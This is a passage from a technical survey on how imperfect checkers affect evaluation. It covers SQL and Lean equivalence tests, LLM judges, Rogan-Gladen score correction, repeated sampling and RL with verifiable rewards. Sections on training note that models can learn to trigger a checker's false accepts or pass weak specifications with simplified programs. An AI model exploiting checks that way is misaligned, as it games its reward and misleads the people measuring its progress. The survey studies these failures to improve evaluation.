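A solver can search systematically for a database that separates two queries. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, used this method, called bounded verification, to rescore text-to-SQL systems. For a size limit K, the check asks whether

Q₁(D) = Q₂(D) for every database D with at most K rows in each table.

The tool fills the tables with unknown values, describes the result of each query as a logical formula and adds the condition that the results differ. The solver then either finds values that satisfy the formulas and this condition or proves that none exist. Our MAX and LIMIT queries always agree when the table has one employee, but when it has two, the solver can give them different names and the same salary, so the results differ.

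Klopfenstein and colleagues tested ten systems on BIRD's 1,533 development questions with K up to 5. They ran both queries on each counterexample to confirm it. The best system's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 58.8%, which moved it from first place to third. The other systems lost between 9.8 and 13.5 points. When the search found a counterexample, it usually took a few seconds. When the tool ran out of time or couldn't handle a query, the original pass stood, so some of the remaining passes may also be wrong.

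Failing to find a counterexample among small databases does not prove that two queries are equivalent on larger ones. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) reports that a fifth of the pairs that an earlier tool, VeriEQL, labeled "checked" in one set of tests were not equivalent. Two of these pairs needed counterexamples of over a thousand rows. Such cases may be rare in text-to-SQL, since SpotIt found few additional differences once K exceeded 3.

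*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* also proves how far the search has to go for conjunctive queries, which join tables and require several conditions to hold at once. If two such queries differ at all, they already differ on a database with at most

2^w × |Q|

rows. |Q| is the number of times the query refers to a table, and w is the number of columns it reads whose values can add repeated rows to the result. For example, one query lists each VIP customer's name once, and another lists it once per customer. Each query uses one table, and only the customer number can add repeats, so the limit is 2¹ × 1 = 2 rows. Two customers with the same name are indeed enough to separate the queries. Searching up to the limit is a complete procedure for this class, but the class excludes our MAX and LIMIT queries.

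A formal proof can cover databases of every size. *SeQLean* (2026) uses Lean to prove that two queries return the same results on every database with a given layout, and can use Lean's mathematical library for queries that involve arithmetic.

Evaluators can save time by running the faster check first. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) runs the equivalence checker VeriEQL during training only if a query's result already matches the reference result. It limits VeriEQL to two rows per table, which would be enough to find a tie between rows.

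### When the reference query is wrong

Much of the fall in SpotIt's scores came from faulty references. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 differences for the system that had ranked first. The model's query was wrong in 26% of cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference was wrong in most of the others. If this sample is representative, model errors account for about 3 of the 12.5 points the system lost.

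One BIRD question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query contains the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, which is meant to exclude both "-" and "+-". The database treats the second part as false, so the query excludes only "-". The reference happens to return the right date on BIRD's database, so execution accuracy passes correct queries. SpotIt compares the queries on other databases, where the mistake changes the result, and none of the ten systems' queries were equivalent to the reference. When the reference is wrong, a more thorough equivalence check can therefore reject more correct queries.

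Audits have found many such errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports problems in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer and harder benchmark. These counts include ambiguous questions and mistakes in the background information as well as wrong queries. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 questions (about 27%) in BIRD's full development set, most often by changing only the query. The two BIRD figures probably differ because the audits used different standards for what counts as an error. *GBV-SQL* (2025) found 245 reference errors in the original Spider's development set, 183 of them among the questions its own system had failed.

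The problem in our example also occurs in BIRD. *SALUS* (2026) describes a question that asks for the account numbers of clients who meet certain conditions. The reference query ends in LIMIT 1, so it returns only one account even if several qualify.

To see how much the errors affect scores, Jin and Zhu took 100 random BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that had problems and reran 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Other systems moved by up to nine places. The exact ranks are uncertain with so few questions, but a 19-point gain is hard to attribute to chance. As part of the corrections, Jin and Zhu also changed the data for six questions, because wrong queries would otherwise have produced the right result.

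### Whether two formal statements mean the same thing

Lean checks proofs, but not whether a formal statement matches the English sentence it came from. When a model translates mathematics into Lean, evaluators often compare its statement with a trusted reference. The two may look different. For example, one may say that a number is even and the other that it leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2.

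Lean's built-in test of equality, definitional equality, is too strict for this comparison. It treats two expressions as equal if they become identical once definitions are expanded and computations carried out. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, note that for a natural number n, n + 0 is definitionally equal to n in Lean but 0 + n is not. This difference comes from how Lean defines addition and doesn't matter mathematically.

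Two-way provability, the obvious alternative, is far too loose. It accepts a candidate statement C for a reference R if Lean can prove both "R implies C" and "C implies R", which makes any two provable statements equivalent. For example, "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are both theorems, so we can prove that either implies the other by ignoring the premise and proving the conclusion directly. Since most references are theorems, a model could pass by stating any other theorem, and a stronger prover would accept more of these unrelated pairs.

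Liu and colleagues restrict the proofs instead. Their metric, BEq, assumes one statement and tries to derive the other. It first searches Lean's library for a result that finishes the proof, then has a language model try with only eleven of Lean's proof commands. The proof must also mention the assumed statement. These limits are meant to allow short conversions, such as replacing "even" with "remainder 0", but not a proof of the whole theorem from scratch. On 200 pairs labelled by experts, BEq made no false accepts and wrongly rejected 19 equivalent pairs, for an accuracy of 90.5%.

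A later version, BEq+, replaces the language model with fixed proof strategies, so its results are easier to reproduce. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports that, on a larger set, BEq+ accepted 48.3% of the correct translations, compared with 30.9% for a simpler check.

Restricted commands can also prove more than intended. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) tested BEq+ on 100 pairs of non-equivalent statements, and BEq+ accepted 54. In 18 of the pairs, one statement copied the other and added an easily proved claim, and BEq+ accepted all 18. Li and colleagues chose the pairs to expose such errors, so 54% is not an estimate of how often BEq+ fails in ordinary use.

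Li and colleagues' own method specifies which steps a proof may take, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from the library. A program then rejects the finished proof if it does not really depend on the assumed statement. This method accepted none of the 100 pairs. On an existing test set, it accepted no non-equivalent pairs and recognised 65.6% of equivalent pairs, compared with 61.8% for BEq+. Those percentages depend on labels that they had revised, often after their own tools had rejected a pair. Under the original labels, the figures are 51.4% and 48.8%.

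Inspecting the proof also makes it safe to use a strong prover. When Li and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol prove the implications without restrictions, it proved both directions for 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs, and the inspection rejected all 45. With the best of four prompts, the model and inspection together recognised 81.1% of equivalent pairs, compared with 65.4% for the automatic search on the same set.

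### Comparing code with its own specification

An equivalence check can also replace a reference answer. In *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026), a model writes both a program and a formal specification of what the output must satisfy. The program is written in Dafny, a language with an automatic prover. The prover normally checks only that the program meets the specification, so a wrong program can pass if the specification is weak. For example, if the task is to return the larger of a and b, the specification "the result is at least a" would accept a program that always returns a.

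The equivalence score therefore also checks in the other direction, that the specification allows only the output the program returns. For a = 3 and b = 5, the weak specification allows 4 but a correct program returns 5, so the pair fails. Requiring the result also to be at least b and equal to a or b fixes the specification.

The human-written specifications in older benchmarks often failed this test. In three of those benchmarks, only 76.2%, 61.3% and 43.1% of the examples passed, though some may have failed because the prover couldn't handle them. VeriEquivBench has 2,389 harder problems. On a subset of newly written problems, the best model produced an equivalent program and specification for only 2.65%, even with four attempts per problem.

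Many of those successes were simplified programs that didn't do what the task asked. The score can't detect this because it is computed without reference to the task. For example, a program that always returns 0 is equivalent to the specification "the result is 0", even if the task asked for something else. Zeng and colleagues therefore translate the specification back into English and have a model compare it with the original request, but this reintroduces the risk that the judge makes mistakes.

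### When equivalence to one reference is the right standard

The main objection to these checks is that, like any comparison with a single reference, they reject correct answers to tasks that have several, such as returning any positive element of a list. A more thorough search for inputs on which two programs differ makes this worse. If two correct programs each choose at random between two valid outputs, they agree on one input half the time, but on all ten of ten inputs only about 0.1% of the time.

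The objection also applies to VeriEquivBench's score. A good specification for finding a number in a sorted list may allow the position of any copy of that number. If the number is 7 and the list contains it twice, the specification allows two outputs but the program returns only one, so the pair fails even though both are correct. For a task like this, the evaluator should write the specification and use it as a checker, testing only whether the program meets it.

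The correct answer to a database question depends on what the user wants. "Name the highest-paid employee" could mean everyone tied for first place or any one of them. For "who is the oldest person?", Zhong and colleagues point out that a table of names and ages, oldest first, would also be a sensible reply. They suggest storing several reference queries. Rewriting the question to cover ties would also work.

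The objection is much weaker when the task is to preserve the behaviour of existing code. If a company translates a program into another language or speeds it up, the old program defines what is correct, even where its behaviour was once an arbitrary choice. Other software may rely on getting the first positive element, even though the original programmer could have returned the last. Checking that the new version runs is therefore not enough. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* cites an industrial study in which about a third of over 3,100 query rewrites proposed by language models returned different results from the originals.

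The same reasoning applies to translation between proof systems. *ITPEval* (2026) scores translations into Lean with a version of BEq, because a translated statement can be valid Lean and still express a weaker theorem.

Even for optimisation, evaluators have to decide which behaviour must stay the same, because the original may not fully specify its output. If Ana and Ben tie, SQL doesn't specify which of them the LIMIT query returns, so a faster version could return Ben where the old one returned Ana. An evaluator should accept either name unless other software depends on the old choice. Speed needs a separate measurement, because a program returned unchanged is also equivalent to the original.

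## How errors in the check distort scores

False accepts raise a benchmark score and false rejects lower it. Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, and the check accepts correct answers at rate s and rejects wrong answers at rate t. The false-reject rate is then 1 − s and the false-accept rate is 1 − t. A fraction s of the correct answers and a fraction 1 − t of the wrong ones pass, so on average

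measured score = a·s + (1 − a)(1 − t).

For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions and get 600 right (a = 0.60). If the check passes 540 of the 600 correct answers (s = 0.90) and rejects 380 of the 400 wrong ones (t = 0.95), 560 answers pass in total. The measured score is then 0.56, four percentage points below the true accuracy.

The next table applies the same check to models of different strength.

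| True accuracy | Points lost to false rejects | Points gained from false accepts | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 13.5% |
| 60% | 6.0 | 2.0 | 56.0% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 0.5 | 81.5% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0 | 90.0% |

False rejects affect strong models most, because most of their answers are correct. Weak models give more wrong answers, so false accepts affect them most. Even a perfect model scores only s, the share of correct answers that the check accepts. OpenAI's audit implied such a ceiling for SWE-bench Verified. Huang and colleagues found that one rule-based mathematics checker accepted 95% of correct answers on one dataset and 86% on another. A perfect model with the same answer style would score nine points lower on the second dataset.

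With the check in the table, the two errors cancel when the true accuracy is one third. The score is too high below that point and too low above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its errors cancel at a true accuracy of 75%, so it would overrate any model less accurate than that.

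### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows s and t can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

a = (measured score + t − 1)/(s + t − 1).

In the first example, the corrected score is (0.56 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.51/0.85 = 0.60. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, and *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) describes the same method for coronavirus antibodies. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges, but it works for any check that returns yes or no.

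The denominator, s + t − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals the rate at which the check accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, here 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A check with a J of 0 accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so its scores contain no information about accuracy and the correction would divide by zero.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate s and t. People grade a sample of answers, and the evaluator runs the check on the same sample. If people mark 100 answers as correct and 100 as wrong, and the check accepts 90 of the first group and rejects 95 of the second, the estimates are 0.90 and 0.95. Another sample would have given slightly different numbers. If m is the measured score on n test answers, and the hand-graded sample has n₁ correct and n₀ wrong answers, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

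[m(1 − m)/n + a²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − a)²t(1 − t)/n₀]/(s + t − 1)².

With 1,000 test answers and the 200 hand-graded ones, the 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 66%. An interval for the raw score that ignored the check's errors would be narrower, at 53% to 59%, but would exclude the true value of 60%. Running the check on more test answers could not reduce the margin below about 4.6 points either way, because the hand-graded sample is small.

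The number of answers people need to grade depends on the case. Lee and colleagues mention about 200 for an interval less than 10 points wide, but their example is unusually favourable. In it, the raw score is 30% and the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off, which makes it narrower. With the same judge and a true accuracy of 60%, 200 graded answers would give an interval about 17 points wide, and narrowing it to 10 points would take about 560.

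Lee and colleagues also suggest grading a small pilot sample first, then collecting more of whichever kind of answer contributes more uncertainty. In our first example that would be correct answers, because the model gives more of them and the check makes more mistakes on them.

The correction can produce impossible values. If a model's raw score is 3% and the check accepts 5% of wrong answers, the formula gives −2.4%, which evaluators usually report as zero. The correction also can't recover missed cases when the check flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge looking for defects in an AI agent's work reported none in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected estimate was still no higher than zero.

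Another approach, prediction-powered inference, starts with the accuracy in the hand-graded sample and adjusts it for any difference between the check's pass rates on the full test set and on the sample. A poor check gets little weight, so the estimate relies mostly on the human grades instead of becoming unstable. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds this kind of method more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. But Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the hand-graded answers differ from the test answers, for example because they are easier. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid in that case if s and t are the same for both sets.

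### When rankings reverse

If s and t are the same for every model and J is positive, the better model still has the higher expected score, but the gap between models shrinks. With a J of 0.85, a true difference of 10 points appears as 8.5.

But a check's error rates can depend on how a model writes. Suppose model A gives bare numbers, while model B writes its answers in words that a rule-based checker often fails to parse.

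| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| Correct answers accepted (s) | 95% | 80% |
| Wrong answers rejected (t) | 95% | 95% |
| Measured score | 68.0% | 61.3% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 70.0% | 75.0% |

Model B is five points better than Model A but scores almost seven points lower. Correcting both scores with error rates estimated only from A's answers slightly widens this mistaken gap, because the correction divides it by J.

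Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge reversed the ranking of two models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it accepted Gemma's correct answers only slightly more often than its wrong ones. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

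Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. When the judge is this inaccurate, no formula can correct much of the error. On mathematics questions, where J was higher and more similar for the two models, the raw scores still put Gemma 4 to 5 points behind, although the two were practically tied.

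Fiedler therefore recommends that evaluators report s, t and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. This requires grading a sample from every model, which takes more work than reusing one sample, and evaluators don't always do it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The error rates came from 164 hand-labelled pairs, none of which compared two human reviewers, but the paper also applied the correction to such pairs, which it calls "a plausible but untested assumption".

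### Repeated sampling with a faulty check

Many systems let a model try a problem repeatedly and submit an answer that passes the check. Suppose a model never solves a problem, but each wrong attempt has an independent 2% chance of passing. The probability that at least one of 100 attempts passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A pass@100 score based on this check would usually count the problem as solved.

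If p is the probability that a single attempt is correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

p·s/(p·s + (1 − p)(1 − t)).

This share can differ greatly between an easy problem and a hard one under the same check, here with s = 0.90 and t = 0.98.

| | Easy problem (p = 0.80) | Hard problem (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that are correct and pass | 72% | 0.9% |
| Attempts that are wrong and pass | 0.4% | 2.0% |
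| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 99% | 31% |

More attempts raise the chance that at least one answer passes the check, but they don't change the last row. On the hard problem, 100 attempts produce an accepted answer about 95% of the time, but the submitted answer is correct only about 30% of the time. With a perfect check, the system would submit a correct answer 63% of the time.

Repeated sampling also changes which problems the accepted answers come from. If half the problems are easy and half hard, about 3% of accepted answers are wrong after one attempt per problem. After 100 attempts, 34% are wrong, because the system submits answers to nearly all the hard problems too.

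Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak model can match a strong one at coding by retrying until a program passes, a hope raised by earlier work. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the check and the extended EvalPlus tests to determine whether programs were correct. Among programs that passed the check, those from weaker models were less often correct. For many weak models, even unlimited attempts would give lower accuracy than a single attempt by GPT-4o.

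They then gave each correct submission a benefit of 1 and each wrong one a penalty, and did not count the computation used. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. If the penalty is high enough, the best number is zero. The right penalty depends on the use, since a bug in security software can do far more harm than one in a script that someone will check anyway.

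Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for the success of repeated sampling and confirmed that the share of correct answers among accepted ones sets the limit. Iyengar also found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 97% of its accepted programs are correct. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 88%. The strong model's wrong programs are probably closer to correct and harder for a small test suite to catch. An estimate of t from an old model may therefore not hold for a new one.

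Using more judges doesn't necessarily help. Iyengar used eight language-model judges to compare one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine calls. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, the vote accepted slightly more of the correct answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more of the wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%), because most of the judges accepted many of the same wrong answers. On GPQA's science questions, the vote accepted fewer wrong answers, and final accuracy rose by up to 4.8 points.

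False rejects do less damage when the model can easily try again. With only one attempt, they can make using a check worse than using none. For one coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, submitting every first patch solved 32.5% of the tasks. Submitting only the patches that a model judge rated at 0.5 or higher solved 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches. The filter would still be worth using if wrong patches did enough harm.

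### Training against a check

Developers also use checks to train models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common version, the model writes several answers to a question and the check gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A false accept therefore rewards the model for a wrong answer, and a false reject penalises it for a correct one. If only one of eight answers is correct and the check rejects it, all eight get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

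This last problem is common in mathematics. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Early in one training run, the checker rejected every answer to about 50% of the questions, while more careful grading by language models found no correct answer to 35%. The model could have learned from the roughly 15% of questions whose correct answers the checker rejected.

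When errors are random, their effect on training depends on J. A correct answer earns an average reward of s and a wrong one earns 1 − t, so the average advantage of being correct is s + t − 1, which equals J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived from this in *Rate or Fate?* that a model should improve when J is positive, drift when it is zero and get worse when it is negative. Their experiments on Python programming showed the predicted change of direction at zero. In their theory, random errors with a positive J slow learning without lowering the accuracy the model eventually reaches. But real training stops after a limited time, so slower learning can still mean a worse model.

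In several experiments, models tolerated considerable noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and randomly inverted the test results for whole groups of answers. Inverting 20% of groups left the final score within one point of training with clean results, though the confidence interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. Inverting 30% left it within about two points. Scattered errors seemed to do more harm. Inverting the results for 10% of individual answers or tests lowered the best score by roughly 4 points, though each of these figures is based on only two runs.

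*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, results stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the references replaced. This was also true of Qwen at 70% in mathematics and science, but both Qwen and Llama performed worse at 50% on graph problems.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the most optimistic earlier results, in which a model trained entirely on wrong reference answers did almost as well as one trained on correct ones. About 16% of those "wrong" answers were correct, because the original references were incomplete or the equivalence check had missed a match. After removing them, Zhu and Kang found that training on wrong answers lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks by 8 to 10 points and worked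 no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box. With 10% of the references wrong, scores fell by 1.5 points.

Models trained on BIRD questions with the original annotation errors were 5–12% less accurate than models trained without those errors. The papers' results agree more than their titles suggest, since small amounts of noise did little harm in both sets of experiments. The harm is clearer when the wrong references match mistakes the model already tends to make, or when they come from real annotation errors.

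Consistent false accepts can be much worse than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals and added errors to an otherwise perfect check. Random errors and consistent false rejects mostly delayed learning. For example, when the check rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and then improved normally. But when the check accepted any answer close enough to the right one, accuracy leveled off well below its normal level. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so the check no longer rewarded greater precision.

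A numeric tolerance that does little harm in a benchmark could be a poor choice for training. A check's overall error rate doesn't predict how much it will harm training. In one comparison, a check that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer only halted progress, while one that accepted them on a single side made fewer errors at the start but caused accuracy to collapse. The most harmful errors in training are generally false accepts that the model can learn to trigger.

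Some false accepts are less harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems. The inflated reward would still have misled anyone who used it to measure progress. The model's answers change as it learns, so s and t can change too. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking its accuracy with a separate, trusted check.

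## Statistical guarantees that depend on the check

Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers with a guarantee, such as a 90% chance that at least one of them is correct. An evaluator establishes this guarantee with a check, so errors in the check can undermine it.

The method needs a calibration set of past questions with known answers, and a nonconformity score S(x, y), which is higher when answer y to question x is less plausible under the model. The evaluator scores the correct answer to each calibration question and uses these scores to choose a threshold. For a new question, the system returns every candidate answer that scores at or below the threshold.

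With nine calibration questions, for example, the threshold could be the highest of the nine scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its correct answer is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. The correct answer therefore scores highest, and is left out of the returned set, 10% of the time. In general, for n calibration questions and a tolerated error rate ε, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.

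The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though the sets will be larger. But it applies to the average over all questions. If 80% of questions are easy and the set contains the answer for 98% of those, the overall rate can be 90% with a rate of only 58% on the hard ones.

### When one acceptable answer is enough

Standard conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set probably contains the stored label, which is more than a user needs when a task has many acceptable answers. In the example about Michael Collins and the Apollo mission, a set containing only the article on Apollo 11 counts as a failure if the stored label is the article on the 2019 film.

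Fisch and colleagues require only that the set contain at least one answer that the admissibility function g accepts. During calibration, they replace the score of the stored label r with the lowest score among all the accepted answers:

M(x, r) = min S(x, y) over all y with g(x, r, y) = 1.

If the film article scores 0.9 and the Apollo 11 article scores 0.2, this question now contributes 0.2 instead of 0.9. If 0.9 was the highest of nine scores and the next highest was 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The system can then drop every candidate that scores between 0.5 and 0.9.

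The guarantee still holds because the evaluator computes M in the same way for every question, so the new question's M is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Whenever that M is at or below the threshold, the set contains the accepted answer with that score. The set is also no larger on average than before. The stored label is itself an accepted answer, so M can never exceed the label's score, and the threshold cannot rise.

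Fisch and colleagues tested this on three tasks. The table shows average set sizes for a 90% target.

| Task | Standard method | Expanded admission |
|---|---|---|
| Find an answer to a question in Wikipedia | 1,245.7 | 198.0 |
| Find a sentence that supports or refutes a claim | 13.8 | 4.0 |
| Find a molecule with the required properties | 429.8 | 84.1 |

The standard sets contained an acceptable answer 98–99% of the time, well above the target, and the new sets did 90% of the time. Averaged over all error rates, the sets shrank by a factor of up to 4.6.

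A set of 198 answers is still too large for most users. The question-answering result also excludes 715 of the 3,610 test questions because their answers were not among the 5,000 candidates the system considered. If we counted them all as failures, the 90% would fall to about 72%.

### Sampling until the set is good enough

A system can't score every string of text that a language model could produce, so Quach and colleagues build the set by sampling:

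1. The model generates an answer.
2. The system rejects the answer if its quality score is too low. This score is the probability the model gave the answer, adjusted for length.
3. It also rejects the answer if it is too similar to one already in the set, as measured by ROUGE-L.
4. Otherwise, it adds the answer and estimates its confidence that the set contains an acceptable one. It stops if the confidence is high enough and returns to step 1 if not, up to a limit of 20 samples.

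In a simplified case, each sample is acceptable with a known probability p, independently of the others. The chance that k samples all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the system needs the smallest k for which this is at most ε:

k = ln ε / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

With p = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 6.46, so seven samples are enough. The chance that every sample fails is 11.8% with six samples and 8.2% with seven.

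In practice, p is unknown and varies between questions. If a model succeeds on 60% of attempts at half the questions and never at the other half, its average success rate is also 30%. None of seven samples would then succeed on about half the questions, and taking more would hardly help.

The evaluator therefore has to calibrate the thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence on real examples. For each combination of thresholds, the evaluator counts the calibration prompts for which the final set contains no answer that passes the check, then uses a statistical test to decide whether the combination is safe. If the true failure rate were above 10%, four or fewer failures in 100 prompts would occur less than 2.4% of the time, so a combination with four failures passes the test at the 5% level, but one with five does not.

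Testing many combinations of thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Quach and colleagues use part of the data to choose and order the promising combinations, then test them in that order on the rest. From those that pass, they pick one that gives small sets and wastes few samples. If none passes, the method returns no thresholds. The method guarantees that, with 95% probability over the choice of calibration data, the sets will contain an accepted answer for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new prompts.

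They applied the method to three tasks, each with its own check:

| Task | Check | Can a wrong answer pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Exact match with a reference, after clean-up | Only if a reference is wrong |
| News summaries | ROUGE-L of at least 0.35 against a human summary | Yes, for example with one wrong name |
| Chest X-ray reports | All 14 labels match those of a radiologist's report | Yes, if the error concerns something the labels leave out |

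On all three tasks, the average failure rate stayed at or below the chosen limit. On trivia questions, using the model's own probabilities to decide when to stop sampling gave sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those from a fixed number of samples. In all these results, an answer counts as acceptable if it passes the check in the table.

Quach and colleagues also offer a guarantee for individual sentences, which is useful when a long report is partly right. The system selects sentences with high confidence scores, and the guarantee limits how often the selection includes an unacceptable one. For X-ray reports, a sentence is acceptable if its ROUGE-L score against some sentence in the radiologist's report is at least 0.4. But if the radiologist wrote "There is no edema", the sentence "There is mild edema" scores 0.75 and passes. The guarantee could therefore hold even when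 the system selects a sentence that contradicts the radiologist's finding.

### Strict checks are safe and lenient ones are not

Let A be the true admissibility function and C the check used for calibration. If C is at least as strict as A, it accepts only answers that A also accepts, so C(x, y) ≤ A(x, y) for every answer. A set that contains an answer passed by C then also contains one that is truly acceptable. It follows that

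P(the set contains a truly acceptable answer) ≥ P(the set contains an answer that passes C) ≥ 1 − ε.

The first inequality is the only new step, and it fails if C can pass a wrong answer.

The simplified sampling case shows the effect of each kind of error. The model is right on 30% of samples, and the target is 90%. The strict check rejects half of the correct answers. The lenient check accepts every correct answer and two in seven wrong ones.

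| Check | Samples that pass | Samples needed | Sets with an answer that passes | Sets with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30% | 7 | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Strict | 15% | 15 | 91.3% | 99.5% |
| Lenient | 50% | 4 | 93.8% | 76.0% |

The strict check more than doubles the number of samples and gives the user more reliability than they asked for. The lenient check produces smaller sets and appears to exceed the target, so an evaluator who looked only at the checks' verdicts would prefer it. However, only 76% of those sets contain a correct answer.

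The proof doesn't cover a check that makes both kinds of error, as most model judges do. The language-model verifier that rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones on MATH problems would pass about 49% of the samples here. The system would again stop after four samples, with the same true rate of 76%. False rejects can offset false accepts, but the evaluator has to measure both rates to know whether they do.

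Fisch and colleagues propose correcting for a learned check's errors by calibrating to a higher target. The evaluator measures how often the most plausible answer that the check accepts is wrong. If this error rate is at most 5%, calibrating to 94.7% gives a true rate of at least 90%, because 0.947 × 0.95 = 0.90. The calculation assumes that the check is no more error-prone on the answers the model ranks as most plausible, which may be false if the check and the model share mistakes. If the error rate is above 10%, no calibration target can raise this bound to 90%.

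### Making expert checks affordable

Human experts could replace a doubtful automatic check, but Quach and colleagues' method may need 20 verdicts per calibration example. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) introduces SCOPE-Gen, which reduces this number. It examines the samples in order and stops at the first acceptable one, since calibration doesn't need the later verdicts.

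This works because SCOPE-Gen has three separate stages. It generates a set of answers, removes near-duplicates, then removes low-quality answers. Each stage has one threshold, which the evaluator calibrates on a separate part of the data. The probability that an acceptable answer survives all three stages is the product of the stages' probabilities. For an overall rate of 70%, for example, each stage could succeed about 89% of the time.

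Kladny and colleagues compared the methods at this 70% target, with 600 calibration examples. On X-ray reports, SCOPE-Gen needed an average of 4.2 verdicts per example instead of 20, or about 2,500 in total instead of 12,000. Its final sets were also about half as large, with 7.4 reports instead of 14.4. On trivia questions, it needed 2.9 verdicts per example instead of 6.6.

Part of SCOPE-Gen's saving comes with a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over possible calibration sets. The earlier method limits the chance of drawing a misleading set. Kladny and colleagues adjusted the settings for a fairer comparison. Their experiments used automatic checks, so they show how many verdicts an expert would have to give but not how reliable those verdicts would be.

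### Running one method with several checks

*SAFER* addresses the questions that a model never answers correctly, which some earlier methods left out of calibration. For each number of samples up to a cap, it computes an upper confidence limit on the share of questions for which no sampled answer is acceptable. It uses the smallest number of samples that brings this limit below a chosen rate α. If no number up to the cap does so, it abstains.

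A second step removes answers the model is uncertain about, and β limits how often this leaves a set with no acceptable answer. The overall error limit is α + β − αβ. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, this limit is 14.5%, and five models had measured error rates of 12.5–13.8% on trivia questions. For one of them, the second step reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. Including the failed questions in calibration made a clear difference. TRON, an earlier method that ignores them, had an error rate above 6% with one model when the limit for the sampling step was 3%.

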